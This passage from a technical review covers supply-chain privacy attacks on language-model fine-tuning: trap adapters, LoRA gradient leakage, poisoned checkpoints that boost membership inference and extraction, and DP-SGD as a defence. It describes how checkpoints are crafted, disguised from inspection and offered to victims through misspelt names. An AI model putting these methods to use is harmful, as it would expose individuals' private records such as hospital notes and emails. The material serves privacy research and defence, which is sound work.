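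This explanation must be incomplete. If normalization removed the adapter's output completely, the output would not affect the loss, its gradient would be zero, and the neurons would store nothing. Presumably the cancellation stops being exact once training changes the adapter's output weights. Normalization in Llama and Qwen, two of the model families in the study, also doesn't subtract the mean, so the proof doesn't cover them, and the accuracy tests used only GPT-2.

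The adapter is also easy to recognise on inspection because its neurons have identical weights and unusual biases. Shi and colleagues suggest checking for both. The custom activation function isn't part of any standard model, so the victim has to run the attacker's code. Participants in a federated system may well do that, since the server often supplies the software, but someone who downloads only a file of weights would not.

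These neurons also lack the mechanism that closes Feng and Tramèr's traps after use. In the main tests, each participant made one pass over its data, in 16 steps of 50 records, before the server read the result. The traps in the 2024 experiments had to hold their contents for 12 or 20 passes. NeuroImprint recovers many more records, but from a much shorter and more closely observed training run.

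### Attacks on low-rank adapters

The most popular kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a large grid of weights W and trains only two thin grids, B and A, whose product B × A is added to W. The width of the thin grids is called the rank and is often between 1 and 64. NeuroImprint still works when the rest of the model uses LoRA, but its own adapter must be the older, full-sized kind because a low-rank version would lose too much of the stored data.

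LoRA offers some protection by accident. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) finds that, in image models with untampered weights, LoRA gives the attacker less information and makes it harder to tell which picture produced a given gradient. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a server that also tampers with the weights can overcome much of this protection.

They explain that the design of the 2024 traps doesn't carry over, because LoRA's grids usually have no activation function after them. Nothing decides which inputs a unit responds to. An attack from 2025 had worked on full-sized adapters, which do have such functions. For LoRA, Sami and colleagues instead alter the codes that mark each token's position, giving every position very large values in a different place. The gradient for each column of B is a weighted sum of all the tokens in the text:

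gradient of column n ≈ Σ αₙᵢ × yᵢ

where yᵢ is the list of numbers for token i. The altered codes make the weight αₙᵢ large for one chosen token and negligible for the rest, so each column reveals one token. With a rank of 4, a block gives up four tokens, and four blocks are enough for a text of 16.

On single texts of that length, the attack recovered nearly every token from three of the four main models. It also worked when the participant used Adam for one local step. The server recovered a smaller share of tokens from longer texts and larger batches, about 79% with 32-token texts and between 42% and 52% with batches of 64 texts.

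Sami and colleagues acknowledge that the altered model is useless for its official purpose, but point out that federated training often runs in the background, such as on a phone charging overnight, and that the server needs only one round. Moderate noise in the gradients did not stop the attack, but limiting their size, as DP-SGD does, defeated it.

These attacks on adapters all rely on a server that receives the changes after a round of training. An attacker who uploads a base model to a public hub does not see those changes, and nobody seems to have built a trap for this setting that survives a complete LoRA fine-tuning run with Adam.

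## Poisoned checkpoints that strengthen later membership inference

Data traps have to be built by hand, and they often damage the rest of the model. Three groups of researchers have since tried a simpler method, in which the attacker trains an ordinary base model a little further towards a hostile goal and uploads the new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The architecture stays the same, and once a victim fine-tunes the checkpoint, the attacker only has to query the resulting model.

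*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, credits Wen and colleagues with moving privacy attacks from the fine-tuning data to the pretrained weights. Their paper cites a 2023 precedent in which Tian and colleagues altered pretrained image models to make property inference easier, whereas Wen and colleagues targeted individual records.

### Raising or lowering the loss on chosen records

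The attacker starts with a list of target records and wants to know which of them the victim will train on. They also need some ordinary data of the same kind, called auxiliary data, to keep the model useful. For CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, the attacker trains the checkpoint to minimise

α × (average loss on auxiliary data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on targets)

The first term preserves the model's abilities. Subtracting the second term favors a high loss on the targets. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms and was 0.5 in the main image tests.

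When the victim fine-tunes the poisoned checkpoint, the loss falls sharply on targets in the private data and less on targets outside it. Poisoning with mislabelled copies works on a similar principle, but here the attacker doesn't alter the victim's dataset.

Raising the loss did not work nearly as well on language models, so for those the attacker changes the minus sign to a plus:

α × (average loss on auxiliary data) + (1 − α) × (average loss on targets)

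The attacker trains the checkpoint to memorize every target before the victim downloads it. Fine-tuning then reinforces memorization of the targets that are in the victim's data, while the model forgets the others and its loss on them rises.

What matters is the gap after fine-tuning, as an invented example shows:

| Checkpoint | Target's loss at the start | After fine-tuning with the target | After fine-tuning without it |
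|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Raised loss | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Lowered loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

It isn't clear why language models need the opposite treatment. Wen and colleagues suggested in their April 2024 preprint that language models can't easily reach as high a loss as vision models. In the version published later that year, they say only that the two kinds of model may memorize differently.

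### Results on photographs and personal details

In the image tests, the attacker had 1,000 targets and the victim fine-tuned CLIP on a random half of the dataset. The attacker then ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 16 shadow models. In the main language tests, the victim fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on Wikipedia text mixed with 1,000 passages of personal details. Each passage appeared ten times, and 500 of the passages were targets. In these tests, the attacker judged membership from the model's loss alone.

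The table shows the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate. The last two columns compare the honest and poisoned checkpoints, using accuracy for images and loss for text (lower loss is better).

| Data | Members found, honest | Members found, poisoned | Performance before fine-tuning | Performance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 13.1% | 89.7% / 88.2% | 96.2% / 95.7% |
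| CIFAR-100 | 5.9% | 16.4% | 64.2% / 66.2% | 84.4% / 83.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 18.8% | 50.3% | 63.4% / 61.5% | 75.0% / 74.8% |
| Invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% | 3.99 / 3.80 | 3.19 / 3.19 |
| AI4Privacy | 4.9% | 87.4% | 3.99 / 3.99 | 3.19 / 3.19 |
| MIMIC-IV hospital records, preprint | 2.4% | 93.3% | 5.01 / 1.42 | 1.48 / 1.28 |
| MIMIC-IV hospital records, published version | 56.0% | 91.0% | 4.52 / 1.48 | 1.57 / 1.38 |

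The two MIMIC-IV rows show different results for the preprint and the published version. For this test, the researchers planted sentences linking invented patients to rare diseases and used a model already trained on medical notes. In the preprint, the unpoisoned checkpoint leaked almost nothing, and poisoning multiplied the true-positive rate by 39. In the published version, the unpoisoned checkpoint already exposed more than half of the members. The published figures are the ones to use, and they make the attack look much less dramatic on this dataset.

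The poisoned MIMIC-IV checkpoint also started with a far lower loss than the clean one, presumably because it had learned the style of hospital notes from the attacker's auxiliary data. A hospital comparing the two would prefer the poisoned one. On six standard language benchmarks, poisoning lowered GPT-Neo's average score only from 55.9 to 54.5.

Poisoning also increased leakage from records the attacker did not target. On AI4Privacy, the attack found 66.4% of non-target members, compared with 87.4% of targets and 4.9% without poison. (The paper prints "0.664%", read here as a fraction because the other two figures are fractions printed the same way.) An attacker may therefore need only records that resemble the victim's, although these non-targets resembled the targets closely because they came from the same collection.

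The attack's true-positive rate remained high after 20,000 fine-tuning steps, the longest run in the test. The paper contradicts itself on how the number of steps affects the attack. It reports that success falls slightly with *fewer* steps, but explains the trend by suggesting that the model forgets the backdoor with *more* steps.

Wen and colleagues also looked for individual weights whose changes would reveal whether a record was in the training data. Each pair of models they compared yielded one to two million candidate weights, but fewer than 50 were consistent across seven pairs. In a model without purpose-built traps, the loss seems to be a far better signal of membership than any single weight.

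### LoRA, quantisation and restricted outputs

The attacker can't control how the victim fine-tunes or serves the model, and some common choices weaken the attack a great deal. One is quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. QLoRA trains LoRA's small added matrices on top of a quantised base model. The figures below are for GPT-Neo and AI4Privacy, again at a 1% false-positive rate.

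| Victim's choice | Members found, honest checkpoint | Members found, poisoned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, all scores available | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Noise added to word vectors in training | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantisation | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantisation | 4.5% | 15.0% |
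| Only the five highest log-probabilities shown | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Watermarked output | 4.8% | 71.3% |

Fine-tuning a poisoned checkpoint with 4-bit QLoRA exposed about as many people as fully fine-tuning a clean one. The poisoned checkpoint still leaked more on average, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.58 for the clean checkpoint. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop in leakage under LoRA to its smaller changes to the model.

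LoRA and quantisation both made the model's predictions worse. LoRA left an unpoisoned model with a loss of 3.31 instead of 3.19. Quantising a fully fine-tuned model to 4 bits raised the loss from 3.19 to 3.58, which increased its perplexity (the exponential of the loss, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) by almost half. Showing only five log-probabilities gives weaker protection on services that let users adjust the odds of particular tokens, because an attacker can recover the hidden scores through repeated queries.

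### Choosing where fine-tuning starts

In *PreCurious*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a checkpoint without a list of target records. The attacker needs a sample from the same source as the private data, but none of the private records. The attacker chooses a starting point from which the model will memorize more during fine-tuning, without singling out any record.

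The best checkpoint for the attacker to release depends on when the victim stops training. If the victim makes a fixed number of passes over the data, the attacker first fine-tunes the model on the sample. The model has then already learned the general style of the data, so more of the victim's training goes into memorizing particular records.

A victim may instead stop training when the model reaches a certain level of performance. The attacker then impairs the model so that it needs more passes over the private records to reach that level. To do this, the researchers trained the model on the sample and then multiplied some of its attention weights by 0.1. The effect was less consistent with LoRA than with older adapters, and the best weights to shrink depended on which of the two the victim used.

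A more aggressive head start also requires knowing which type of adapter the victim will use. Beforehand, the attacker attaches a random adapter, freezes it and trains the base model around it, which is the reverse of the usual procedure. When the victim attaches a different random adapter of the same type, the combination fits the data almost immediately. The attacker can encourage the victim to use that type by recommending settings in the model's documentation.

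To test a record x, the attacker computes

loss of the fine-tuned model on x − loss of the released checkpoint on x

A strongly negative value suggests membership. The checkpoint's loss indicates how difficult the record is, so it serves the same purpose as the shadow models in the likelihood-ratio attack.

The main tests used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and 20 passes over the data. For a fair comparison, the attacker facing an honest checkpoint could use the same sample to train a reference model. Each cell gives the members found at a 1% false-positive rate, first with the honest checkpoint and then with the crafted one.

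| Data | Older adapters | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 8.5% → 16.2% | 3.1% → 17.4% | 14.2% → 30.2% |
| PubMed medical papers | 11.5% → 92.3% | 26.6% → 52.7% | 90.2% → 100% |
| Penn Treebank, a text collection | 16.6% → 96.9% | 36.7% → 98.0% | 66.5% → 100% |

The paper's headline figures are increases of 8, 131 and 36 times on the three datasets, for older adapters at a 0.01% false-positive rate. The 131-fold increase was from 0.52% to 68.33%. The eightfold increase, on Enron, was from 0.3% to 2.4%, which still left nearly all the emails undetected.

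The gain depends heavily on the subtraction. In a test with a shorter head start that used only the fine-tuned model's loss, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 1.05% to 1.20% on Enron and fell on PubMed. But the checkpoint is public, so anyone who knows that the victim used it can also do the subtraction.

The basic head start is also hard to call tampering, because an honest publisher of a medical language model would also train a general model on medical text. The victim gets a better model, too. On Enron, the perplexity of the adapter version fell from 19.8 to 17.2. Specialised checkpoints published in good faith may therefore also increase the exposure of private fine-tuning data.

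### How PreCurious fares against defences

A heavy penalty on large weights did little to reduce the leak. On Enron with LoRA, the attacker still found 86% of members at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 38% for a clean checkpoint. Deduplicating the fine-tuning data helped more, but a poisoned checkpoint with heavy deduplication still leaked more than a clean one without any.

DP-SGD worked much better against membership inference. With ε = 1, the attack found 0.86% of Penn Treebank members at a 1% false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

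A suspicious victim could also compare the checkpoint with the original for signs of memorization before using it. To avoid detection, the attacker can restore some layers to their original weights. Liu and colleagues state that the disguised checkpoint still amplifies the risk, but their results are inconsistent. On PubMed with older adapters, the attack found 2.7% of members using the disguised checkpoint, fewer than the 11.5% it found using an unpoisoned one. With LoRA, it found 93.9% using the disguised checkpoint, more than it found using the undisguised version.

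The extraction results are weaker than those for membership. The victim trained with DP-SGD at ε = 0.05, a very strict setting. The attacker generated 1,000 texts and kept the 100 most promising. On Penn Treebank, the share of two-token sequences in those 100 texts that also appeared in the private data rose from 66% to 92%. The share fell from 21% to 18% for 50-token sequences, which are long enough to reveal something.

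In a second test, the attacker already had the victim's emails with the phone numbers and addresses masked, as might happen if a company published an anonymised dataset and later trained on the original. With the poisoned checkpoint, three email addresses scored above 47 bits of exposure, the level at which a ten-letter string should rank first among all possible ones. None did with an honest checkpoint. The researchers estimated these scores from a fitted curve because ranking all 26¹⁰ candidates is infeasible, and three addresses are too few to support a firm conclusion.

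### Unlearning damaged copies

*Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses machine unlearning to make a later model memorize more data. Unlearning was designed to make a model forget data by training it in the direction that raises the loss.

They started from a common remedy for overfitting, which is to train on slightly altered copies of each text alongside the original. The attacker does the opposite. They take the candidate records, damage each copy by inserting, deleting or swapping about 10% of its characters or 30% of its words, and push the model's loss on those copies up:

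new θ = θ + η × ∇L(θ; damaged copies), subject to L(new θ; plain text) ≤ limit

Here L is the average loss. The limit keeps the model usable, and the researchers checked it on 500 ordinary Wikipedia passages. Presumably the model learns that near-variants of a record are unlikely, so fine-tuning has to fit the exact wording. After fine-tuning, members had a lower loss than with an unpoisoned checkpoint, and the gap between members and non-members was wider. Too much noise in the characters weakened the attack, because the copies no longer resembled the originals.

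For data extraction, the attacker knows only the first 20% of each text. They use the original model to generate an ending, then make the model unlearn it. This makes a plausible but wrong continuation less likely, much as *Loss Landscape Poisoning* later did through training records. Unlearning these generated endings worked better than unlearning random words.

The researchers tested GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and Llama 2 with 7 billion, on news abstracts and on Wikipedia text mixed with AI4Privacy records. The membership columns compare the best attacks on the unpoisoned and poisoned models at a 1% false-positive rate. This comparison slightly favors the poisoned model, because its result is the best of six attacks and the unpoisoned model's is the best of two. The extraction columns show how many of 500 endings were recovered in full.

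| Model and fine-tuning | News, members found | Personal details, members found | News, endings recovered | Personal details, endings recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, full | 8.2% → 24.0% | 19.2% → 61.6% | 93 → 177 | 8 → 32 |
| GPT-Neo, full | 6.0% → 10.6% | 24.2% → 51.2% | 79 → 120 | 42 → 103 |
| Llama 2, LoRA | 5.2% → 6.4% | 7.4% → 10.6% | 6 → 18 | 0 → 5 |
| Llama 2, 4-bit QLoRA | 5.2% → 7.4% | 6.0% → 10.4% | 5 → 17 | 0 → 0 |

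The loss of quality is negligible in most settings, as Rashid and colleagues say, but with full fine-tuning on the personal details, Llama 2's perplexity rose about 20%, from 9.2 to about 11. A victim who had an unpoisoned model to compare against could notice the difference.

Their success is surprising because Wen and colleagues had poor results when they raised the loss on language models. An important difference is that unlearning acts on damaged copies of the records and leaves the exact records alone.

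Rashid and colleagues also tried the lowered-loss method of Wen and colleagues on Llama 2 and the news data. It found 9.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, against 8.2% for a simple loss attack on the unpoisoned model, and its AUC was slightly lower. They explain that the checkpoint memorizes members and non-members alike. The method depends on the model forgetting the non-members during fine-tuning, but it evidently didn't forget them enough, because both groups still had a low loss afterward. This is the most direct evidence that the results on small models may not carry over to larger ones. However, Rashid and colleagues propose a competing attack. The original tests also used personal details that appeared ten times each, so model size may not be the cause of the difference.

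### What each attacker must know

| Attack | Needed to prepare the checkpoint | Needed about the fine-tuning | Needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Candidate records, or very similar ones, and ordinary data | Nothing | Confidence scores |
| Liu and colleagues | A sample from the same source, by default as large as the private dataset | When the victim will stop; for some versions, the type of adapter | Losses, and the records to test |
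| Rashid and colleagues, membership | Candidate records and some plain text | Nothing | Losses |
| Rashid and colleagues, extraction | The opening of each private text | Nothing | Generated text only |

A publisher who wants to know whether a company trained on its articles already has the candidate records. A hospital curious about another hospital's patients doesn't have their records, but it has many similar notes, so PreCurious suits it. It is harder to imagine an attacker who knows how private texts begin. Standard forms have predictable openings, but many people's records then share the same opening, so it doesn't identify a particular person.

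All of these attackers also need the victim to choose their checkpoint. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), which studies membership inference on LoRA models built from unpoisoned checkpoints, sets poisoning aside because it typically requires "sophisticated supply-chain attacks". That seems too strong for an attacker who will take any victim, since anyone can upload a model, but it is fairer for one who wants a specific hospital's data. Liu and colleagues suggest luring victims with misspelt model names and fake newer versions of a package, but they did not test whether anyone would be fooled.

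### From small models to current ones

The largest model in the original experiments was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, from 2023. Among the models tested, larger ones usually leaked more. Wen and colleagues got strong results on language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and one with 350 million was the only clear exception to the trend. With five passes over the Enron emails, PreCurious raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 2.4% to 6.3% on a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, and from 6.4% to 29.3% on one with 774 million. But the unlearning attack recovered 103 endings containing personal details from GPT-Neo and only 32 from the much larger Llama 2.

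The fine-tuning method may matter more than model size, and the evidence on LoRA is mixed. With LoRA, poisoning was highly effective on small models trained on each record many times (ten copies or 20 passes), but it added only a few percentage points on Llama 2, which was trained for at most five passes. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that unpoisoned LoRA models were highly resistant to data extraction, even under a looser definition of memorization. This is consistent with Rashid and colleagues recovering only a handful of endings.

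Other researchers have started to use these attacks as tests. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) ran PreCurious on Enron to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and a more compact adapter. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of the three attacks on a current model with tens of billions of parameters.

Attacks on unpoisoned checkpoints have meanwhile improved. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look only at positions where a fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token, and check whether the right token has become more likely than it was in the base model. Their attack requires no training and found 14.0% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.8% for earlier work.

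The 2024 and 2025 papers mostly used simple loss comparisons as the baseline when measuring how much poisoning a language model helps, so an attacker with the new score may now get part of that benefit without poisoning anything. The new score might work even better on a poisoned checkpoint, but nobody appears to have tried combining them.

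## Differential privacy when the attacker supplies the base model

DP-SGD's differential privacy guarantee holds for any base model, including a tampered one, whereas most other defences work only if the victim notices the tampering or the attacker hasn't planned for them. The guarantee weakens as ε grows, and experiments with hostile starting weights have made large values of ε harder to justify.

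### How DP-SGD works

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program picks each training record with a small probability q, which gives a random batch.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
3. It adds up the gradients, then adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
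4. It divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the weights as usual.

If the clipping bound C is 1, clipping shrinks a gradient of length 50 to length 1. No record can move the sum of gradients by more than C, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Loss clipping adds no noise and has no such guarantee.

Each step still leaks a little. The random choice of batch reduces the leak, because an attacker can't be sure that a given step used the record at all. A composition theorem then gives the cost of k steps that each satisfy differential privacy with a small ε:

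total ε = ε × √(2k × log(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

Here δ′ is an extra allowance for failure. With 1,000 steps at ε = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.00001, the total ε is about 1.6, whereas adding up the steps' ε values would give 10. Training software uses even tighter bounds on the total.

### Why the starting weights don't matter to the proof

An attacker can choose weights that give one record an enormous gradient, but DP-SGD shrinks that gradient to length C and adds the same amount of noise as usual. The privacy proof holds for any weights at every step, including the first. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, point out that the guarantee holds even when the starting weights are adversarial. It also holds for poisoned datasets, because the definition compares any two datasets that differ in one record, regardless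 of who supplied the other records.

The differential privacy guarantee holds only if the attacker chose the weights without seeing the private records. A base model already trained on those records may leak them by itself, and noise added later can't undo that.

The noise should also make data traps unreadable. A trap for a CIFAR-10 photograph spreads the gradient over 3,072 weights, one for each pixel value. With C = 1, each weight receives a signal of about 0.018 on average, while the noise on each has a standard deviation of σ, often around 1. Feng and Tramèr's extraction experiments did not add this noise. An attacker who already knows the record has an easier task, because they only need to check whether the weights moved in the direction that record would push them.

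### From epsilon to attack success

The basic inequality for membership inference, true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ, can be looser than necessary. It uses a single pair of ε and δ, and a DP-SGD run satisfies many such pairs at once. If every step uses the whole dataset, the attacker's task is as hard as telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart:

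true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, give the formula linking μ to ε and δ and say that this description approximates DP-SGD well. The table calculates both limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ in the first and setting it to 0.00001 in the second.

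| ε | Most members an attack can find, from the inequality | From the two bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 7.7% |

Setting ε = 8 therefore gives some protection, but it is weak. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an attacker who reached the bell-curve limit could correctly identify 77 members for every non-member they mistook for one.

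### The hope that real leakage is smaller

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites CIFAR-10 results that show why practitioners accept large values of ε. The best private model with ε of about 1 was 60% accurate, and accuracy above 80% required ε of about 8. Models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%. Feng and Tramèr cite a production federated learning system with ε above 8.

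Practitioners could justify such values by arguing that the proof is too pessimistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) explains that the proof assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, although most developers release only the final model. Researchers still use this assumption because they have few ways to analyse the final model by itself.

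Audits seemed to support this argument. An auditor trains many models with and without a target record, attacks them, and works out the smallest ε that could explain the attack's success. For example, if the attack finds 20% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, ε must be at least log(20), or about 3.

*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) used poisoned records as targets and got higher estimates of ε than earlier audits, but these were still far below the proven values. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a proven ε of 8, the best estimate they could support was 1.1.

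Nasr and colleagues reached the proven value in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) with an attacker who saw every training step and chose the whole dataset. More realistic attackers did much worse, and the researchers concluded that "differential privacy is conservative" in practice. Their follow-up, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), got similarly close on ordinary datasets, again with an attacker who saw every step. Hiding the intermediate models therefore seemed to add a lot of protection.

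### A unit that fires on one record

Feng and Tramèr tested that belief with a hostile base model. One unit in its second-to-last layer takes a large value for a single known record, the target, and zero for every other input. In ordinary training, the weights leading out of that unit change only if the target is in the training data. The attacker compares the model's scores for the target before and after fine-tuning, and a clear change reveals membership with 100% accuracy.

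DP-SGD adds noise to those weights whether or not the target is present, so the attacker has to detect the target's effect through the noise. The backdoor makes this effect as large as DP-SGD allows. Suppose the model labels the target "dog" when the right answer is "cat". Because the unit's value is so large, almost all of the target's gradient falls on the two weights that link the unit to those categories. With C = 1, the clipped gradient is about +0.71 on the "dog" weight, −0.71 on the "cat" weight and zero elsewhere. The other records' gradients are zero on both weights.

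This is the worst case in the proof, and it happens at every step that includes the target. The attacker doesn't need to see those steps, because the target pushes the same two weights in the same direction each time. Ignoring the learning rate and batch size, the combined change in the two weights after T steps is

n × C + noise with standard deviation σC√T

where n is the number of steps that included the target, or zero if it wasn't in the data. In the run with a proven ε of 8, the victim trained for 15,600 steps with σ = 1, and about 156 of them would have included the target. The noise has a standard deviation of about 125, so the centres of the two possible distributions are about 1.25 standard deviations apart.

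Feng and Tramèr calculated ε from these two distributions instead of training hundreds of models:

| Layers the victim trained | Proven ε | Estimated ε | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 | 0.64 | 36% |
| Last | 3 | 2.2 | 42% |
| Last | 5 | 3.6 | 43% |
| Last | 8 | 5.8 | 42% |
| Last three | 3 | 2.2 | 52% |

The estimates assume that the target's whole gradient falls on the intended weights. The researchers measured at least 97%, which lowers the estimates somewhat.

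An outsider who supplied the base model can therefore get close to the proven limit while seeing only the final model. Even so, with a proven ε of 8, the same two distributions imply that the attack would find only about 3% of targets at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Feng and Tramèr call such values of ε unsafe when the model's provider is untrusted. This is fair in the sense that the attacker gets most of the leakage the guarantee permits, but each target still has a good chance of escaping detection.

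The test was also narrow. It used a small convolutional image network, pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The researchers froze all but the last one or three layers, so training couldn't disturb the part that recognises the target. If the victim supplies a fresh final layer, the target's wrong label could change during training and spoil the attack. The researchers judged this unlikely from a rough calculation and left it out of their estimates. They also say the tampered model performs well, which overstates accuracies of 36% to 52% with ten categories.

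### Good pretraining can have a similar effect

Annamalai and De Cristofaro made their starting weights by pretraining a small network on data similar to the victim's, without adding a special unit. They did this so that ordinary records would produce small gradients and the target, a blank image, would stand out. On MNIST, five passes of pretraining halved the average gradient in the first private step and nearly doubled the estimated ε.

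They trained 200 models for each estimate, half of them with the target, and averaged five such estimates:

| Proven ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pretrained start | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

The researchers call these weights worst-case, but an honest publisher who pretrains on similar data might produce much the same weights. A base model that suits the victim's task can therefore bring actual leakage closer to the limit set by the privacy guarantee, even if no one has tampered with the model.

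When the victim trained only the last layer of a larger network, the starting weights hardly changed the estimated ε. With a proven ε of 10, the estimate was 9.19 for random starting weights and 9.33 for crafted ones, although the paper's introduction gives 7.69 and 8.30.

Such estimates are often too high. Many auditors try several cut-offs for their attack and report whichever gives the largest ε, without adjusting for that choice. In simulations by Dorseuil and colleagues, audits that claimed 95% confidence overstated the true value up to 19% of the time. With corrected methods, the estimate for the last-layer experiment fell from 9.14 to 8.06 at a proven ε of 10, and from 0.63 to 0.16 at a proven ε of 1. The corrected methods are conservative, so bias accounts for only part of the drop. Feng and Tramèr avoided this problem by calculating the attacker's success rates exactly instead of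 estimating them from trained models.

The evidence that hostile weights bring leakage near the proven limit is therefore good for large ε but limited for small ε. *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2026) uses a newer method that also starts from worst-case weights, and reports estimates close to the claimed values. The method takes a lot of computation, around 500 hours on an A100 graphics processor for a CIFAR-10 audit.

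### Can a better proof rescue a large epsilon?

A proof that covered only the final model might justify a lower ε for the same noise. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) showed that this improvement can't hold for every loss function. It constructed a loss whose gradients keep a running total of the evidence about the target in the model's weights, so the final model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together.

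That loss is artificial, but hiding the intermediate models doesn't always help with more ordinary losses either. Cebere and colleagues found in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) that hiding them gives no extra protection when batches are large enough relative to the noise, though it may help when batches are small. This is a problem for language models, because *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that useful private training depends on very large batches.

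In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) offer a rule of thumb instead of a proof, estimating the final model's leakage as if the model were linear. No existing audit they tried on image or language tasks found more leakage than the estimate. Annamalai explains that with a linear loss, the final model leaks only through the number of times training used the target, obscured by the total noise. Feng and Tramèr's backdoor produces the same two distributions, which would explain why their estimates level off at about 72% of the proven value. But the rule can't replace a guarantee, because Steinke and colleagues built artificial examples in which it underestimates the leakage.

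Proofs that make extra assumptions give stronger guarantees. The first such proofs required the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth (its gradient changes gradually as the weights change). Under suitable conditions, the leak then stops growing however long training continues. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses, so later work removed that requirement. Chien and Li's *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) instead requires the weights to stay within a bounded region and the gradient to satisfy a weaker form of smoothness. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also does without convexity if the loss is smooth and the region bounded.

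A victim can keep the weights within a bounded region by pulling them back after each step. Smoothness is harder to ensure, because it depends partly on the base model. A unit with a huge output makes the loss change sharply when the weights attached to it change, so the victim would presumably also need to cap the outputs of frozen layers. Feng and Tramèr conclude that any better bound for the final model must include an assumption that rules out backdoors.

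Modi and colleagues try to reduce the measured leak without changing the proven ε. During training, they filter out records that look unusual to the privately trained model. In audits that plant a strange record, this brought the estimated ε close to zero with little loss of accuracy. They argue that it is often unrealistic to assume an attacker controls gradients directly, because the trainer computes them. A hostile base model weakens that argument, since Feng and Tramèr's backdoor gives a chosen record almost the worst possible gradient without access to the training run.

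### What private fine-tuning of language models costs

A small ε is safer for a victim who doesn't trust the base model, but the resulting loss of performance varies widely. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured the performance of two small Google models after fine-tuning. With ε = 3, four of the five scores fell by 4% to 13% for Gemma 2, which has 2 billion parameters, and by 9% to 39% for the 1-billion-parameter VaultGemma. Raising ε to 8 recovered little of the loss. For example, one of Gemma 2's scores was 0.926 without privacy, 0.871 with ε = 3 and 0.874 with ε = 8. A victim willing to accept the performance at ε = 8 could therefore have had the much stronger guarantee of ε = 3 with little further loss.

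The cost rises faster in *JUMP* (2026), which tested membership inference on diffusion language models. The researchers fine-tuned one on scientific papers with LoRA, keeping everything the same except the noise:

| Target ε | Perplexity (lower is better) | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 |
| 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 |
| 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 |

Even an ε of 20 reduced the attack almost to random guessing. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) found the same pattern on older GPT-2 models. Without differential privacy, a membership attack on the fully fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter version had an AUC of 0.978. With DP-SGD, the AUC was about 0.58 for every fine-tuning method, and lowering ε further made little difference. At ε = 1, the differential privacy guarantee limits the AUC to about 0.73.

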